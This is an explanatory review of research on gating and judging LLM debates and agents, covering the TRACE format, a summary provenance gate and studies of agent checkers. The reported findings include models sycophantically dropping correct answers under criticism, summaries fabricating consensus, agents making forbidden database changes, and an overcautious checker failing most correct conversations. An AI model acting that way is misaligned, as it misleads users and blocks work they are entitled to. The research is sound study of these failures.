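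How well a model seemed to handle criticism depended on which model judged it. Chang and Geng had GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2 assess the same responses. In GPT-4o's assessment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 17.1% of its correct answers under criticism, but criticism still produced a net gain of 30 correct answers. In GPT-5.2's assessment, it abandoned 33.3%, with a net loss of 11, and its classification changed from "discerning" to "sycophantic". Two of the other four models also got a worse classification from the stronger judge, and none got a better one.

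Chang and Geng treat GPT-5.2's assessments as correct, which is plausible, but a disagreement between two judges does not by itself show which is right. If a gate had required models to resist bad criticism, Claude would have passed with one judge and failed with the other.

The audit also cannot find an error that the working repeats consistently. In 51 problems about cause and effect, no version of the audit led any of the models to the right answer. Their working was well organized and led logically to the conclusion but contained the same bias. Alice's false invoice total would pass the audit too, because her subtotals add up.

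Even when an audit finds an error, asking for a repair may not help. On the causal problems, the auditor detected 77% to 91% of errors, depending on the model, but the models left about half of the detected errors uncorrected. An authoritative tone made GPT-3.5 abandon correct answers more often, by 14.8 percentage points, but didn't make it correct more wrong ones. A polite auditor suggested that Claude might have missed a setup fee, which the problem didn't mention, and Claude added the fee, changing its correct answer of $9,500 to $11,403. A gate that sends arguments back for revision can therefore make sound arguments unsound.

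### Testing each claim by its own standard

TRACE (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence), which Chang and Chang published in July 2026, is a format for recording an argument together with the verdict on it. A program, usually with a model's help, splits the argument into claims, gives each one a type and applies the standard for that type. For example, a deduction has to be valid, and a generalization needs an adequate sample.

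The argument for funding music lessons combines a statistical claim (musical pupils do better at maths), a causal one (lessons are the reason) and a practical one (schools should pay for lessons). The causal claim might be wrong, because family income could explain both the lessons and the results, or schools could steer pupils who are good at maths towards music. The practical claim also requires comparing lessons with alternatives such as maths tutoring.

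Debaters then look for objections, and the program records which arguments attack which. In Chang and Chang's example, someone answers the objection about income by citing studies that accounted for income, but they did so only partly, so the objection stands. The causal claim stays open until there is better evidence, such as a trial that assigns lessons at random, and the demand for funding fails because it depends on that claim. The program derives the verdict from these recorded attacks, not from a vote by the debaters. As in GRASP, however, a false argument survives if nobody attacks it.

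Chang and Chang also point out that if all the evidence is observational, no amount of debate can justify a causal conclusion more precise than that evidence allows. Suppose half of all pupils take music lessons, and 60% of them pass a maths test, compared with 50% of the rest. Debate over these figures alone cannot establish how much of the difference the lessons caused.

- If every pupil took lessons, the current musicians would contribute 30 points to the overall pass rate. The others could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so the pass rate would be between 30% and 80%.
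- If no pupil took lessons, the current non-musicians would contribute 25 points and the others 0 to 50, so the pass rate would be between 25% and 75%.

Without further assumptions, the effect of lessons on the pass rate could be anywhere from −45 to +55 points. A debater who says lessons raise it by 10 points claims far more than the data show, even if the argument is well written. Further assumptions can narrow the range, but they need to be justified.

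### Gates before totals

TRACE applies its gates before adding up any scores. A record fails if it accepts too many premises without evidence, treats a correlation as a cause, or reaches a causal conclusion narrower than the evidence permits. A table in the paper marks a fourth gate, for conclusions that overstate their support in other ways. The weighted total matters only for records that pass, and anyone who reports it must also report the individual scores and any failed gates.

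A failed gate can also lead to a request for evidence instead of a rejection. In an invented example about a flood, a planner wants to send a rescue boat through a channel. A forecasting model gives the plan a 92% chance of success, and the plan would be approved on that score alone. But conditions are very different from those the model can reliably predict, so the plan fails the gate, and a current view of the channel is recorded as the missing evidence. A drone then finds debris there, and the planner uses another route.

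Chang and Chang call ungated debate with holistic scoring, meaning CRIT scores applied to SocraSynth and EVINCE debates, "this research program's earlier evaluation mechanism". TRACE still uses debate to find objections and CRIT to assess arguments, and a proposed benchmark, TRACE-Bench, includes the older method as one of its baselines. They don't say the older method failed.

The same paper credits SocraSynth and EVINCE with external adjudication, meaning that something other than the debaters' agreement decides the verdict. This seems overstated for EVINCE. Its CRIT scores come from outside the debate, but they only weight an average of the debaters' own answers, and its measures of agreement come entirely from the debaters.

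TRACE-Bench would consist of short arguments with records written by human annotators. Researchers would remove one part of TRACE at a time and measure the effect. Chang and Chang commit in advance to considering the gates "decorative" if removing them does not change how often the system accepts fluent but unsupported arguments. They also include a version in which one model call writes the whole record, to test whether the separate stages justify the extra calls.

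Nobody has reported running the benchmark, so there is no evidence yet that TRACE judges arguments better than holistic scoring does. The benchmark's main measures are how often the system accepts bad arguments and whether its requests for evidence are useful. A gate that rejected every argument would score perfectly on the first measure, so the benchmark's more general measure of correct verdicts deserves equal weight.

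A good result would still depend on accurate records. Chang and Chang acknowledge that "gates verify field consistency, not field truth". If a model mistakenly recorded that a study assigned music lessons at random, the causal claim could pass every gate.

### Whether a change of mind had a reason

TRACE also includes measures of how a debate reached its conclusion. The warranted convergence ratio is the share of all movement in the debaters' belief that happened in turns with new evidence:

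WCR = Σ |b_t − b_(t−1)| · e_t / Σ |b_t − b_(t−1)|

Here b_t is the belief after turn t, and e_t is 1 if evidence that passed an audit arrived in that turn and 0 if none did. Suppose two debaters start out 80% confident that the old bridge can be repaired:

| Turn | Belief afterwards | Change | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | None |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Inspection report |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | None |

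The belief moved by 0.60 in total, of which 0.40 came with the report, so the ratio is 0.67. Chang and Chang call the remaining 0.33 a sycophancy index, because it reflects concessions made without evidence. That label may not fit turn 3, in which the debaters might have come to understand the report better.

The ratio doesn't show whether the debaters' confidence moved in the direction the report warranted, either. The ratio would still be 0.67 if the report had said that the supports were sound and the debaters had become less confident anyway, or if the report had been forged and had passed the audit.

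The formula can also miss copying. When GPT-4 and Claude swapped probabilities in EVINCE's jaundice debate, their average for hepatitis C stayed at 32.5%. If the formula uses that average as the belief, it would not count the swap as movement.

Two of the other measures test more directly whether a verdict depends on the right premise. One removes a decisive piece of evidence and judges the case again. The verdict on the bridge should change if the inspection report is removed, but not if the speeches are reworded. The other gives an uninvolved judge the evidence without the debate. Chang and Chang do not claim that any of these measures tracks the truth.

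### A gate on the summary

Other researchers have put gates into working systems. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, September 2026) studies model-written summaries of debates, which may describe a compromise the debaters never reached. Its Active Provenance Gate uses a second model to check each sentence of the summary against the record of the debate and its source documents. The gate blocks the summary unless at least 95% of the sentences have support. If the summarizing model fails three times, the system publishes a report of the disagreement instead.

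The gate was tested on 90 simulated meetings of a crisis committee with a fixed budget. The table shows the average share of supported sentences and how often the gate blocked the final attempt.

| | First draft | After revision | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe conflict | 28.8% | 61.7% | 75% |
| Mild conflict | 18.3% | 58.6% | 60% |

The revisions helped, but most summaries still failed. The starting figures were very low partly because the prompt pushed the writer towards a consensus and gave it no explicit way to report that there was none. Masłowski and Chudziak did not test the simpler remedy of allowing the writer to report a lack of consensus.

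The result depended heavily on which model checked the summaries. When the same small model wrote and checked them, it wrongly approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. A stronger checker gave the same texts an average support score of only 30% and rejected 63.3% of the summaries whose conflicts could not be resolved. Masłowski and Chudziak also warn of circularity, because a model supplies the scores that measure the improvement. They have not yet compared its judgments with human judgments.

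Thirty-three people compared the gated output with an ordinary summary. In a case of severe conflict, 75.8% found the gated version more faithful to the evidence, and they trusted it more (3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45). Readers may therefore accept an admission of disagreement, though most participants were students or graduates and none had to act on the report.

Even with a perfect checker, the gate passes a false claim that appears in the debate or its documents, because it checks the summary against those sources. It can also pass a summary of twenty sentences with one unsupported sentence, because the condition is a percentage, even if that sentence is the one announcing an agreement. TRACE's gate on unsupported premises uses a rate too, so it has the same weakness unless the permitted rate is zero.

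### Gates that rejected valid requests

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested gates on AI agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. The tests show how gates behave when a model's approval decides whether something happens, though they did not involve debates. Without gates, the agents changed the database when they should have refused in 60 of 540 conversations (11.1%). Nearly all of these cases involved the airline, whose rules require more refusals.

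Im added three gates. A model checked each change before it happened, the agent could revise a rejected change, and the conversation ended if the revision also failed. Im then compared conversations with all three gates to conversations with none, separately for two agent models and both businesses. No effect remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The individual results were mixed. At the airline, the smaller agent made a forbidden change only without gates in 11 pairs of conversations and only with gates in four. At the shop, the larger agent succeeded only without gates in 17 pairs and only with gates in four. Both differences could be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit at the airline.

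Part of the harm at the shop may have come from the checker seeing only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, the agent tried to make a permitted change to an order, but the order's status appeared at character 950. The checker repeatedly objected that nothing confirmed the status, and the system blocked the change. Im traced only a few conversations this closely, but 59% of the shop's database results were longer than 800 characters. The checker was also a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the experiment is weak evidence about gates with better information and a more capable checker.

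Im also compared ways of detecting errors after the fact, using 120 conversations that two human annotators had assessed. A simple rule flagged any conversation in which the agent changed the database when it should not have, or failed to change it when it should have. The annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change in 11 conversations. GPT-4.1-mini approved 10 or 11 of these, depending on what it was shown, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol approved six.

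The rule caught all 11 cases, but this was almost guaranteed because an unexpected change was part of their definition. The wider comparison is more informative because it covers every conversation in which the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong, including changes with the wrong content.

| Checker | Wrong decisions caught, of 53 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
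| Simple rule | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's policy | 51 | 40 |

With the written policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught almost every wrong decision, but it also failed most of the conversations that people had judged entirely correct, so using it as a gate would block a lot of legitimate work. The rule raised few false alarms, but it missed 25 cases in which a change was due and the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The rule also works only if someone has specified in advance whether each request calls for a change. The benchmark includes this information, and a company could specify it for routine requests, but nobody could do so for every claim in an open debate.

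### What the judge has to notice

A short calculation shows when a gate is worth having. Let d be the chance that a judge notices a fatal flaw, and w the chance that, without a gate, the argument's strengths outweigh a flaw the judge has noticed. An ungated score then accepts the flawed argument with probability (1 − d) + dw. A gate that rejects every noticed flaw accepts it with probability 1 − d, so the improvement is dw. If strengths outweigh half of the noticed flaws, the results are:

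| Chance of noticing the flaw | Accepted without a gate | Accepted with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 10% | 95% | 90% |

In Masłowski and Chudziak's work, the small model that checked its own summaries was close to the bottom row. A stricter gate would not have helped with flaws the model didn't recognize.

A gate may also raise d somewhat, because it makes the judge consider a condition they might skip when giving a holistic verdict. A council that must record whether the bridge's supports are sound is more likely to ask for an inspection. But to find the rust, the council still needs that inspection, or a debater who knows about the rust and can show it to them.
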